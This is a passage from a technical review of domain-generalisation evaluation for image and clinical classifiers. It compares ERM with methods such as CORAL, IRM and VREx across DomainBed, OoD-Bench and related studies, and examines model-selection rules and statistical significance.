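A tester can compute this for any q from one set of results, provided that each group looks the same in use as in the test set. But testing a classifier under new conditions, such as darker or more distant pictures, requires pictures at each level of darkness or distance.

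### Four test sets for an animal classifier

Suppose a park service wants a classifier to identify ten species in pictures from automatic cameras. It has labelled images from three parks and plans to install cameras in several more. In the existing parks, deer are mostly in forest and antelope mostly on open grassland. The developers want to compare plain training with one alternative, and then check the finished classifier.

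The developers could start with Terra Incognita, because they expect the network to face new camera locations. They would hold out each of the four locations in turn and report all four accuracies as well as the average, since very low accuracy at one location would matter to a park. NICO++ would be a sensible addition because it has many more kinds of object and tests unfamiliar surroundings without depending on the peculiarities of four cameras. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet are less relevant because they mostly test changes in image style, such as from photographs to cartoons or clip art, and the park's cameras only take photographs. If the network starts from pretrained weights, the developers also need to consider whether the pretraining data included the test images.

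The third test set would be the hard one-to-one version of Spawrious, because neither of the first two isolates reliance on the background. The background of every image is known, the breeds look fairly alike, and a classifier that used only the background would score zero. Its fixed split must not be changed. The developers have to retrain the network on the classes in each of these three benchmarks, so the results apply to the training method and not to the finished classifier.

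The park service would have to make the fourth test set itself. It could collect 250 pictures for each of four groups: deer in forest, deer on grassland, antelope in forest and antelope on grassland. None of the pictures should come from the cameras that supplied the training data. With 250 pictures in a group, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a serious weakness in that group. The developers would run the masked-animal check on the set before relying on it.

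Imagine that the two training methods then gave these results:

| | Usual habitat | Unusual habitat | 90% usual | 50% usual | 10% usual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95% | 55% | 91% | 75% | 59% |
| Alternative | 85% | 75% | 84% | 80% | 76% |

The first two columns of figures are measurements, and the other three follow from the formula. Plain training is better if more than two thirds of the animals appear in their usual habitat, and the alternative is better otherwise. Ranger surveys of where deer and antelope graze in the new parks would help the developers choose between the two methods.

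## Running a fair comparison of training methods

The hypothetical accuracies in the park service example would reflect the two training methods only if the developers had given both the same network, data and amount of tuning. Many published comparisons did not meet that condition. DomainBed, a testbed Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020, sets out a common procedure for meeting it, which papers still follow in 2026. Its 2021 version compares plain training (ERM) with 13 other methods.

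### Four families of training methods

R_e is a network's average loss on training domain e. The network has two parts, a feature extractor φ and a final classifier w that turns the features into a label. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average of the R_e. Most of the other methods add a penalty to this average, change its weighting, or alter the images or features used to compute it.

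CORAL, MMD and DANN try to make the features look alike in every domain, in the hope that they will look the same in a new domain too. CORAL compares means and covariances:

minimise average of R_e + γ · average over pairs of domains (‖μ_d − μ_e‖² + ‖C_d − C_e‖²)

Here μ_e is the mean feature vector in domain e, C_e is the covariance matrix, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD penalises the maximum mean discrepancy between the domains' features instead. DANN trains a second network to predict the domain from the features, and trains the feature extractor to increase that network's error. CDANN, a variant, does this separately for each class.

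Alignment does not remove a spurious feature that is equally common in every environment. In Colored MNIST, each colour appears on half the digits in every environment, so a network that uses only colour incurs no CORAL penalty. CDANN could in principle detect this reliance on colour, because the class-1 colour appears on 90% of class-1 digits in one training environment and 80% in the other.

IRM and VREx look for predictors that work equally well in every domain. IRM requires a single classifier w to be the best one for every domain, given the features:

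minimise Σ R_e(w, φ), where w also minimises R_e(w, φ) for each e separately

This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so in practice IRM penalises the slope of each domain's loss with respect to w, which is zero at a minimum. VREx uses a simpler penalty:

minimise average of R_e + λ · variance of R_e

On the coloured digits, the result of VREx depends heavily on λ. With error rates as the losses, using colour alone gives errors of 0.10 and 0.20 in the two training environments, with a mean of 0.15 and a variance of 0.0025. Using shape alone gives 0.25 in both, with no variance. The VREx objective is therefore lower for shape than for colour only if λ is above 40. DomainBed draws λ from 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so about 57% of the draws are above 40.

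GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss:

minimise the largest R_e

DomainBed's version of GroupDRO treats each domain as a group and gives it a weight. At every step it multiplies the weight by exp(η · R_e), where R_e is the domain's loss and η is a step size, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two domains had constant losses of 1.0 and 0.2 and η were 0.01, the harder domain's weight would rise from 50% to 69% after 100 steps and 98% after 500. This reweighting would not help on the coloured digits, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in the worse training environment and shape only 75%. GroupDRO could penalise the use of colour if the groups were combinations of class and colour, but then someone would have to label the spurious feature.

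Mixup, SagNet and RSC alter the images or their features during training. Mixup blends two images from different domains, using a random proportion a:

x′ = a · xᵢ + (1 − a) · xⱼ

minimise average of a · loss(yᵢ, f(x′)) + (1 − a) · loss(yⱼ, f(x′))

SagNet randomises the style of an image's features and keeps the content. RSC repeatedly blanks out the most strongly activated features, by default the top third, so the network has to learn to use the others.

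Three of DomainBed's methods fall outside these families. MLDG simulates the shift from one training domain to another, while MTL and ARM give the classifier a summary of the domain along with each image.

### The DomainBed procedure

1. Choose one domain for testing, and randomly divide the images of every domain into an 80% part and a 20% part.
2. Start every method from the same network. For photographs and drawings, this is a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Fine-tune all of it except the batch normalisation layers, which rescale features using statistics that differ between domains. For the MNIST datasets, use a small convolutional network.
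3. Apply the same random crops, flips, colour changes and occasional greyscale conversion for every method. Leave the MNIST digits unaltered.
4. Draw 20 random sets of hyperparameters for each method and test domain. Include shared ones, such as the learning rate, as well as the method's own, such as γ or λ.
5. Train a network with each set on the 80% parts of the training domains, and choose one by a stated model selection rule.
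6. Measure the chosen network's accuracy on the 80% part of the test domain. Repeat with each domain as the test domain, and average the results.
7. Repeat everything three times with new splits, starting weights and hyperparameters, and report the mean and its standard error.

PACS has four domains, so this takes 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 training runs per method. The whole study trained about 58,000 models. Many papers repeat only the final training run, so their error bars leave out the variation from the hyperparameter search, which Step 7 includes.

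### Model selection rules

In ordinary machine learning, a developer chooses hyperparameters on validation images that resemble the test images, but in domain generalisation such images are supposed to be unavailable. In this table of rules for choosing hyperparameters, A, B and C are the training domains and D is the test domain. DomainBed uses the first three rules, and Ye and colleagues add the fourth.

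| Rule | How it chooses | What it assumes | What it reveals about D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Highest accuracy on the 20% parts of A, B and C | D resembles the training domains | Nothing |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | Train on two of A, B and C and score on the third, for each in turn; retrain the best setting on all three | D differs from A, B and C much as they differ from one another | Nothing |
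| Test-domain validation, or "oracle" selection | Highest accuracy on the 20% part of D | Labelled images from D are available | Labels from D, though DomainBed allows only one check per hyperparameter set, on the final checkpoint |
| Out-of-distribution (OoD) validation | Highest accuracy on a separate set that follows neither the training nor the test distribution | A model that does well on this set will also do well on D | Whatever the set has in common with D |

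Many papers use "leave-one-domain-out" to mean testing on each domain in turn, rather than a way of selecting models. *DSP-Reg* (2026), for example, describes its protocol as leave-one-domain-out cross-validation but selects models on images from the training domains.

Training-domain validation can choose the wrong model when a correlation in the training data doesn't hold in the test data. On Ye and colleagues' NICO split, a classifier that uses only the setting scores about 96% on the two training environments and 10% on the test set. If a second classifier recognised the animals and vehicles themselves and scored 90% everywhere, training-domain validation would still choose the first. Leave-one-domain-out validation would too, because snow indicates a vehicle in both training environments.

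Ye and colleagues use OoD validation for NICO. A classifier that relies on the setting scores only 50% on their balanced validation set, so the rival scores higher. But the set also provides the information that the setting is unreliable, and a developer could not have built it without knowing which correlation would break. They also use OoD validation for Camelyon17, where the validation set is part of the official benchmark. For Colored MNIST and CelebA, they chose test-domain validation because they feared that the models with the best training accuracy would have poor test accuracy.

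Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark. They recommend that researchers who use it label their results clearly and limit access to the test domain. They also argue that a training method is incomplete until its developers specify how to choose its hyperparameters, since that choice depends on assumptions about how the test domain relates to the training domains.

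### What DomainBed found

These are the average accuracies with training-domain validation, in per cent. Rotated MNIST consists of digits turned by six different angles.

| Method | Colored MNIST | Rotated MNIST | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | 51.5 | 98.0 | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| SagNet | 51.7 | 98.0 | 77.8 | 86.3 | 68.1 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 67.2 |
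| Mixup | 52.1 | 98.0 | 77.4 | 84.6 | 68.1 | 47.9 | 39.2 | 66.7 |
| MLDG | 51.5 | 97.9 | 77.2 | 84.9 | 66.8 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 66.7 |
| **ERM** | 51.5 | 98.0 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| MTL | 51.4 | 97.9 | 77.2 | 84.6 | 66.4 | 45.6 | 40.6 | 66.2 |
| RSC | 51.7 | 97.6 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 65.5 | 46.6 | 38.9 | 66.1 |
| DANN | 51.5 | 97.8 | 78.6 | 83.6 | 65.9 | 46.7 | 38.3 | 66.1 |
| ARM | 56.2 | 98.2 | 77.6 | 85.1 | 64.8 | 45.5 | 35.5 | 66.1 |
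| VREx | 51.8 | 97.9 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 65.6 |
| CDANN | 51.7 | 97.9 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 65.8 | 45.8 | 38.3 | 65.6 |
| IRM | 52.0 | 97.7 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 65.4 |
| GroupDRO | 52.1 | 98.0 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 66.0 | 43.2 | 33.3 | 64.8 |
| MMD | 51.5 | 97.9 | 77.5 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 42.2 | 23.4 | 63.3 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beats ERM by more than one point on average under any of the three model-selection rules, and that none of the improvements is statistically significant. The one-point claim does not quite match their figures for leave-one-domain-out validation, where CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, a gap of 1.8 points. The gap is 0.9 points with training-domain validation and 0.5 with test-domain validation.

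CORAL and ERM differ more on Office-Home than in the averages. CORAL is 2.2 points ahead there, and each method has a standard error of 0.3. A t-test gives a p-value below 0.01, but the table allows 91 comparisons with ERM, so about one p-value that low is likely by chance. CORAL is also 2.0 to 2.8 points ahead on Office-Home under the other two rules, but those results come from overlapping sets of training runs and add little independent evidence.

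The methods score similarly partly because most of them reduce to plain training (ERM) when the penalty weight, γ or λ, is close to zero. Training-domain validation will select such a setting whenever the penalty lowers accuracy on the training domains.

The study also compares ERM with the best figures in earlier papers:

| Dataset | Best earlier figure | ERM in DomainBed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotated MNIST | 97.2 (DIVA) | 98.0 |
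| VLCS | 75.9 (G2DM) | 77.5 |
| PACS | 87.8 (RSC) | 85.5 |
| Office-Home | 65.5 (DDAIG) | 66.5 |
| Average | 81.6 | 81.9 |

DomainBed's results only weakly support the claim that ERM beats the state of the art. Earlier papers built every domain of Rotated MNIST from the same 1,000 digits, while DomainBed used the full dataset. Without Rotated MNIST, the two averages are almost equal, at 76.4% and 76.5%. On PACS, three earlier methods had done better than DomainBed's ERM, but the accuracy of one of them, RSC, fell from 87.8% in its own paper to 85.2% in DomainBed. That is slightly below ERM, so RSC's published lead may have come from the set-up. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that their results do not refute the earlier papers, since better implementations might still beat ERM.

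### Colored MNIST under three selection rules

The choice of rule matters most on Colored MNIST. DomainBed rotates its three environments, so the published averages combine one test in which colour reverses its meaning with two in which it does not. The reversed environment gives a clearer picture:

| Method | Reversed: training-domain | Reversed: leave-one-domain-out | Reversed: test-domain | Average: training-domain | Average: leave-one-domain-out | Average: test-domain |
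|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 28.7 | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 |
| CORAL | 9.9 | 10.2 | 31.1 | 51.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| GroupDRO | 10.0 | 10.2 | 36.8 | 52.1 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| MMD | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50.6 | 51.5 | 36.8 | 63.3 |
| VREx | 10.2 | 10.1 | 55.2 | 51.8 | 36.9 | 67.0 |
| IRM | 10.2 | 23.1 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |

With training-domain validation, every method scores about 10% on the reversed environment, which is the score a model would get by using colour alone. With test-domain validation, IRM scores 30 points higher than ERM there. A paper could therefore report that IRM is no better than ERM on this dataset or much better, depending on which validation method it used.

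Even the successes are modest. IRM's 58.5% is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the 75% achievable from shape alone. MMD's 50.6% might come from networks that learned almost nothing, since a penalty strong enough to prevent learning would raise a network's score from 10% to 50%.

Something similar probably explains ERM's low average with leave-one-domain-out validation. When the 10% mismatch environment is the test domain, the rule involves training on the 20% environment and scoring on the reversed one, and vice versa. A network that learned colour would score about 10% and 20% in those two checks, while an untrained network would score 50% in both. The rule would therefore select networks that had learned nothing, which is consistent with ERM's score of 50.0% on that test domain, compared with 71.7% under training-domain validation.

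ARM's average of 56.2% with training-domain validation has a different cause. It scored 82.0% on the 10% environment, above the 75% maximum for a classifier that is trained on the other two environments and classifies one image at a time. ARM summarises the domain from a batch of test images, which partly indicates how reliable the colour is. That is legitimate if images arrive in batches from one source, but ERM does not have this information.

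### How comparisons go wrong

A new method can look good because its inventors tuned it carefully and the baseline carelessly. The rule used to select the model also matters. On PACS, DomainBed's ERM scored 83.0%, 85.5% or 86.7% depending only on this rule, a range wider than many claimed improvements. A new method scoring 86% would beat the first two figures but not the third.

A short search can also be unfair to complicated methods. *Moment Alignment* (2025) reduces the number of hyperparameter sets from 20 to 5 to save time, and argues that the comparison is still fair because the limit applies to every method. But if one in ten hyperparameter sets works well for a method, a random search of five has a 41% chance of including a good one, compared with 88% for a search of 20. DANN has about ten more hyperparameters than ERM, so it probably loses more from a short search.

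The choice of backbone, the pretrained network that extracts the features, can affect accuracy more than any choice of training method. Replacing ResNet-18 with ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy on PACS from 79.1% to 85.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report an average gain of 3.7 points, but that average seems to include the two MNIST datasets, which use a different network. The average gain on the other five datasets is 5.3 points. Changing the data augmentation changed accuracy by less than one point.

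Scores may not be comparable even when papers use the same backbone. Ye and colleagues used ResNet-18 because they expected smaller networks to show larger gaps between methods. Their ERM reached 81.5% on PACS, 2.4 points above DomainBed's ResNet-18, but they kept 90% of the training images for training instead of 80% and did not freeze the batch normalisation layers. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) freezes the whole backbone, so that any difference between methods comes from the training objective. Its ERM scores 62.2% on PACS and 37.6% on the sketches, where DomainBed's ERM scores 79.3%. Freezing is a reasonable way to isolate the objective, but it makes the scores of little use for comparison with other papers, and a method that helps with frozen features may not help when the whole network is trained.

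Selection on test data is harder to rule out, because some papers do not say how they chose their hyperparameters. Such selection can inflate a score, and a longer search can inflate it more. When DomainBed's search on PACS used 100 hyperparameter sets instead of 20, ERM's accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.0% under test-domain validation but fell from 85.5% to 85.2% under training-domain validation. However, it also rose from 83.0% to 84.4% under leave-one-domain-out validation, which does not use test labels, so the gain under test-domain validation is not clear evidence of inflation.

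*Moment Alignment* defends test-domain selection as the more realistic rule, arguing that few people would deploy a model without checking it on some target images. This is a fair point, but a developer with labelled target images can also train on them, so the comparison should include a baseline that does. A small target sample also gives an imprecise estimate of accuracy. With 100 images, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, more than the gap between most methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried limiting the number of test images available for selection and found the variance unacceptably high.

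The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two ways information can leak even under strict rules. First, researchers see scores on the same test domains for years, and those scores influence which ideas they pursue. Second, pretraining brings in another dataset. Ye and colleagues therefore did not use pretrained weights for NICO, whose animal and vehicle classes largely overlap with those in ImageNet.

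Three repetitions are too few to detect small differences. With only three, a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.3 standard errors on each side of the mean. ERM's 46.1% on Terra Incognita has a standard error of 1.8, so its interval runs from about 38% to 54% and includes every other method's score in the table. On PACS, a typical standard error of 0.6 implies a standard deviation of about one point between repetitions. Reliably detecting a one-point difference between two methods would then take about 17 repetitions of each.

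One failed run can also change a method's rank. MMD's 23.4% on DomainNet has a standard error of 9.5, which would fit two repetitions near 33% and one near 4%. In the first version of the study, from July 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported 39.4% for MMD on DomainNet, with a standard error of 0.8. MMD's average across datasets was 0.2 points below ERM's in that version, instead of 3.3. Researchers should publish the score of every repetition so that readers can tell a poor method from an unstable one.

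### Later revisions of the protocol

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu et al., 2023; published at CVPR 2024) recommends testing each trained model on several domains instead of one, and using self-supervised pretraining or training from scratch to avoid the leak from ImageNet's labels. Yu and co-authors measure possible leakage as the difference between test accuracy under test-domain selection and under training-domain selection. They found that this difference shrinks on DomainNet and NICO++ when each model is tested on several domains.

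Using several test domains reduces how much a method can gain from a lucky choice of hyperparameters. Suppose that 20 hyperparameter settings are equally good on average, but their accuracies on any one domain vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. Choosing the setting with the highest accuracy on one test domain then gains about 3.7 points by luck, while choosing the one with the highest average over four test domains gains about 1.9.

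Their measure of leakage, the difference in accuracy between test-domain and training-domain selection, is imperfect because it is also large when training-domain selection fails. In DomainBed, the difference for ERM is 1.2 points on PACS, 6.3 on Colored MNIST and 6.9 on Terra Incognita. The Colored MNIST figure is partly due to the fact that training-domain validation favours models that rely on colour, which would be a problem even if nobody had looked at the test labels.

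Most 2026 papers keep DomainBed's basic design. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses 20% of each training domain for validation, with three random seeds and no target data. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) extends the design to models that combine several kinds of input, and compares nine methods with standardised backbones, splits, tuning and model selection.

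Some details of DomainBed's protocol have changed as later papers reused it. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports 20 train-validation splits with three repetitions of each, and attributes this to earlier practice. DomainBed instead uses 20 sets of hyperparameters. Taken literally, 20 splits would measure how results vary with the choice of images, but not with tuning. A paper that claims to follow DomainBed should therefore list its hyperparameter search ranges, number of draws and selection rule.

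*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares rules for selecting a checkpoint. It trains five methods, including ERM, on PACS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita, in 540 runs with 51 saved checkpoints each. It applies every rule to the same checkpoints, so any difference in accuracy comes from the rule and not from a lucky training run. The researchers developed their own rule on PACS and froze two of its components before applying it to the other two datasets. They did not decide in advance how to combine the results, so they label some comparisons exploratory. Their confidence intervals also do not fully account for seeds shared between runs, so they may be too narrow.

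DomainBed's score is an average over three separate searches, each of which may choose different hyperparameters. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) instead selects one configuration by its average validation accuracy over three seeds and reports that configuration's test accuracy. The study uses motion data, but its protocol would also work for images. Its score is closer to the performance of what a developer would deploy, but the error bars no longer include variation between hyperparameter searches.

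The activity study also compares methods with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which is a paired test. Pairing results from the same test domain removes the differences in difficulty between domains, which are often much larger than the differences between methods. The test needs at least six pairs to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05, so three seeds on one test domain are too few, however large the difference between methods.

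## What the comparisons found: plain training against elaborate methods

In DomainBed's comparison, no method clearly beat plain training (ERM), but the headline figures are averages over seven datasets, and only Colored MNIST has a deliberately broken correlation. A method that helps with one kind of shift and hurts with the other could score about the same as ERM on such an average. Ye and colleagues therefore compared ERM with 15 other methods on two groups of datasets, four with mainly diversity shift and three with mainly correlation shift.

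### OoD-Bench's results

Ye and colleagues adapted DomainBed's code, and 13 of the 16 methods they tested are also in DomainBed. The other three are ANDMask and IGA, which favour updates that are consistent across the training domains, and ERDG, which adds an entropy penalty. Ye and colleagues kept DomainBed's hyperparameter search but used a ResNet-18, except on Colored MNIST, where they used a two-layer fully connected network.

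These are the accuracies of seven of the methods, in per cent, with standard errors. The first four datasets have mainly diversity shift.

| Method | Terra Incognita | PACS | Camelyon17 | Office-Home | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ERM** | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 |
| RSC | 43.6 ± 0.5 | 82.8 ± 0.4 | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 62.9 ± 0.4 | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 74.3 ± 1.9 |
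| MMD | 38.3 ± 0.4 | 81.7 ± 0.2 | 94.9 ± 0.4 | 63.8 ± 0.1 | 50.7 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 0.5 | 68.9 ± 1.2 |
| SagNet | 42.3 ± 0.7 | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 95.0 ± 0.2 | 62.7 ± 0.4 | 30.5 ± 0.7 | 85.8 ± 1.4 | 69.8 ± 0.7 |
| VREx | 40.7 ± 0.7 | 81.8 ± 0.1 | 94.1 ± 0.3 | 63.5 ± 0.1 | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | 36.8 ± 1.1 | 80.4 ± 0.3 | 95.2 ± 0.2 | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |
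| IRM | 42.0 ± 1.8 | 81.1 ± 0.3 | 95.0 ± 0.4 | 63.0 ± 0.2 | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |

Ye and colleagues gave each method a ranking score. A method gained a point for each dataset where its accuracy was more than one ERM standard error above ERM's, and lost a point for each where it was more than one below. No method had a positive score on both kinds of shift. RSC and MMD scored +2 on the diversity-shift datasets and SagNet scored +1, but all three had negative scores under correlation shift. VREx and GroupDRO scored −1 under diversity shift and +1 under correlation shift.

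The largest gains over ERM were on Colored MNIST, where IRM reached 60.2% and ERM 29.9%. IRM showed no clear gain on the two photographic datasets, scoring 1.8 points below ERM on CelebA and 1.2 points above it on NICO. The best method on CelebA reached 87.5%, only 0.3 points above ERM. One reason may be that ERM left less room for improvement on these datasets. It had already learned much more than the spurious feature, since it scored 87.2% on CelebA and 72.1% on NICO, where relying on that feature alone would give 50% and 10%.

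### Testing the ranking score

The score does not account for the standard error of the method being compared with ERM, and ERM's standard error on PACS is 0.0. SagNet therefore gains a full point on PACS for beating ERM by 0.1 percentage points, although SagNet's standard error is 0.4. Under diversity shift, MMD and SagNet have positive scores even though their average accuracies over the four datasets, 69.7% and 70.4%, are below ERM's 70.5%.

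Chance alone can produce such scores. If each method has three normally distributed results, a method exactly as good as ERM would gain or lose a point on 55% of datasets. Its total across four datasets would be +2 or higher about 16% of the time, so two or three of 15 such methods would probably score that high. Two methods did so in the actual comparison. Ye and colleagues warn that the score does not show that one method is definitely better than another.

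A stricter rule is to count a difference only if it exceeds twice the combined standard error, √(a² + b²), where a and b are the two methods' standard errors. For example, RSC leads ERM by 1.0 point on Terra Incognita, but the combined standard error is √(0.5² + 0.9²) = 1.03, so it gains nothing. The scores then become:

| Method | Diversity shift: published | Diversity shift: recomputed | Correlation shift: published | Correlation shift: recomputed |
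|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | +2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| MMD | +2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| SagNet | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| VREx | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| GroupDRO | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| IRM | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

VREx now appears to beat ERM on both kinds of shift, but its point under diversity shift comes from a lead of 0.3 on PACS, where both methods happened to have very small standard errors. Pooling the errors of all 16 methods gives a more typical standard error of about 0.4 for each method. With that value, VREx's lead is too small to earn a point, while RSC's lead of 1.3 on PACS still earns one.

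RSC and GroupDRO still have scores of opposite sign on the two groups, but the evidence is weak. RSC's negative score comes from CelebA, where the difference barely exceeds the threshold. Every positive score under correlation shift comes from Colored MNIST, a toy dataset. GroupDRO gets its positive score there with 32.5% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, and MMD's 50.7% is about what guessing would give.

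The results still show that no method clearly beats ERM on both kinds of shift, that IRM and VREx make large gains on the coloured digits, and that MMD and GroupDRO do clearly worse than ERM on Terra Incognita. They give much weaker support to the claim that methods specialise in one kind of shift or the other.

The model selection rule also differs between the two groups, so a method might do better on one group because of the rule. Results also depend on implementation. MLDG was 8.5 points below ERM on PACS and 15.2 below on Terra Incognita, but in DomainBed it was 0.6 below on PACS and 1.6 above on Terra Incognita.

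In Ye and colleagues' ImageNet-V2 run, ERM reached 32.4% and RSC 28.3%, which they also cite as a reversal of RSC's success under diversity shift. The gap is 2.9 combined standard errors, so it is probably real, but it is doubtful that ImageNet-V2 has strong correlation shift. CORAL's result there is weak evidence either way, because ImageNet is a single domain. Unless Ye and colleagues divided it, CORAL had no domains to align and was the same as ERM.

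### Shifts built from image attributes

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, controlled the shift directly. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six datasets, four of simple objects plus Camelyon17 and the wildlife pictures of iWildCam. In each dataset they chose one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance, such as shape and colour. For the object datasets, they could then build three shifts:

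- **Spurious correlation.** In training, each shape nearly always has its own colour, apart from N images in which shape and colour are unrelated.
- **Low-data drift.** Some colours appear in only N training images.
- **Unseen data shift.** Some colours never appear in training.

In the standard test set, every combination of shape and colour is equally common. Low-data drift is a useful addition because OoD-Bench's two measures cannot detect it.

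No method was best in every comparison. CycleGAN was the most consistent under spurious correlation. It is a generative model that redraws a training image with a different nuisance attribute. Pretraining on ImageNet was best under low-data drift and among the best on unseen attributes. Methods designed for domain generalisation, including IRM, CORAL and DANN, gave limited gains and were rarely much better than ordinary data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images.

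The results depended on the task. Random colour changes were essential on two of the object datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, where the tissue stain may carry information. When Wiles and colleagues made colour the label and shape the nuisance in one dataset, every method generalised almost perfectly to unseen shapes.

Wiles and colleagues present their results as progress over ERM, in contrast to DomainBed, but the two studies use different baselines. DomainBed's ERM already includes ImageNet pretraining and augmentation, which Wiles and colleagues count as methods that improve on the baseline. Their baseline oversamples rare combinations of attributes, which requires knowing the nuisance attribute. Both studies are consistent with the view that starting weights and training images matter more than the training objective.

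Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) later extended this design to several shifts at once in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*. They evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test sets. In one pair, colour might predict the shape while some backgrounds are missing from training. Spurious correlation was the hardest single shift, and adding other shifts to it barely reduced accuracy further.

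These are some of their average accuracies, all with a ResNet-18. The attribute datasets include photographs of faces and clothes as well as simple objects. The real-world datasets are iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the satellite images of FMoW.

| Method | Attribute datasets, from scratch | Attribute datasets, pretrained | Real-world datasets, from scratch | Real-world datasets, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
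| **Plain ResNet-18** | 62.4 | 81.5 | 53.9 | 61.6 |
| RandAugment (random alterations) | 71.5 | 85.3 | 51.9 | 68.3 |
| AutoAugment (a learned set of alterations) | 69.7 | 85.9 | 52.2 | 70.3 |
| L2D (learned changes of style) | 66.4 | 82.6 | 52.7 | 68.2 |
| ADA (adversarial noise) | 63.0 | 80.2 | 52.9 | 69.7 |
| PnD (detects and removes spurious correlations) | 68.2 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| GroupDRO | 63.3 | 81.2 | 48.2 | 64.4 |
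| IRM | 59.8 | 80.3 | 39.5 | 57.9 |

Jeon and colleagues conclude that simple augmentation performs best overall on both synthetic and real-world data. Their table supports this for the attribute datasets. On the real-world datasets, augmentation was slightly worse than the plain network when training started from random weights. With pretraining, it was clearly better than the plain network, but ADA was within a point of the best augmentation. IRM may have done poorly partly because each model trains on a single source dataset, while IRM needs several environments to compare.

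Jeon and colleagues also report that methods that help with one kind of shift tend to help with others. OoD-Bench's ranking scores show the opposite pattern, but the recomputed scores give little reason to prefer the OoD-Bench account.

### Hospital data

In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared ERM with seven other methods on chest X-rays and intensive-care records. For the X-rays, they trained on two American collections, kept a third for validation and tested on PadChest, which comes from outside the United States. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with guessing giving 0.5.

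When the network predicted eight diagnoses at once, ERM reached 0.862 with training-domain validation and no method did better. For pneumonia alone, ERM reached 0.718 and CORAL 0.756, but ERM's five results had a standard deviation of 0.053, so the difference could easily be noise. A network trained on PadChest itself reached 0.841, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

They also created spurious correlations. In the intensive-care data, where the task is to predict death in hospital, they added a false entry to each patient's record that copied the outcome with some errors. In the most extreme case, the entry was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, but for 90% in the test region. In other cases, they raised the average error rate in training to 30% and 50%, which made the entry less useful for prediction.

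| Average error rate of the false entry in training | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.305 | 0.400 (IGA) |
| 30% | 0.694 | 0.726 (IGA) |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.872 (CORAL) |

Changing the training method helped most under the extreme correlation, but even there the best method did worse than guessing, while ERM without the false entry scored about 0.88. Selecting models on a region where the entry was wrong half the time raised ERM's score from 0.305 to 0.678, roughly four times the gain from changing the training method.

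These gains were in tables of measurements over time, not images. For the X-rays, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues created a link between gender and pneumonia by leaving out some patients. In one training collection, 20% of the remaining men and 2% of the women had pneumonia, compared with 5% of each in the test set. ERM scored 0.640 and the best other method, CORAL, scored 0.653, a difference well within the noise. The study therefore offers no evidence that the methods overcome spurious correlations in medical images.

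### Why plain training is hard to beat

Strong pretraining is one plausible explanation. If a pretrained network can already recognise objects in many styles, a training objective has less to correct. In Jeon and colleagues' study, pretraining raised the plain network's score on the attribute datasets by 19 points, more than any change of method did. It also turned PnD's lead of nearly 6 points over the plain network into a deficit of almost 4.

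But pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, because the real-world datasets in the same study showed the opposite pattern. ADA was 1.0 point behind the plain network when both started from random weights and 8.1 points ahead when both started from pretrained ones. Ye and colleagues also trained from random weights on NICO, and no method clearly beat ERM.

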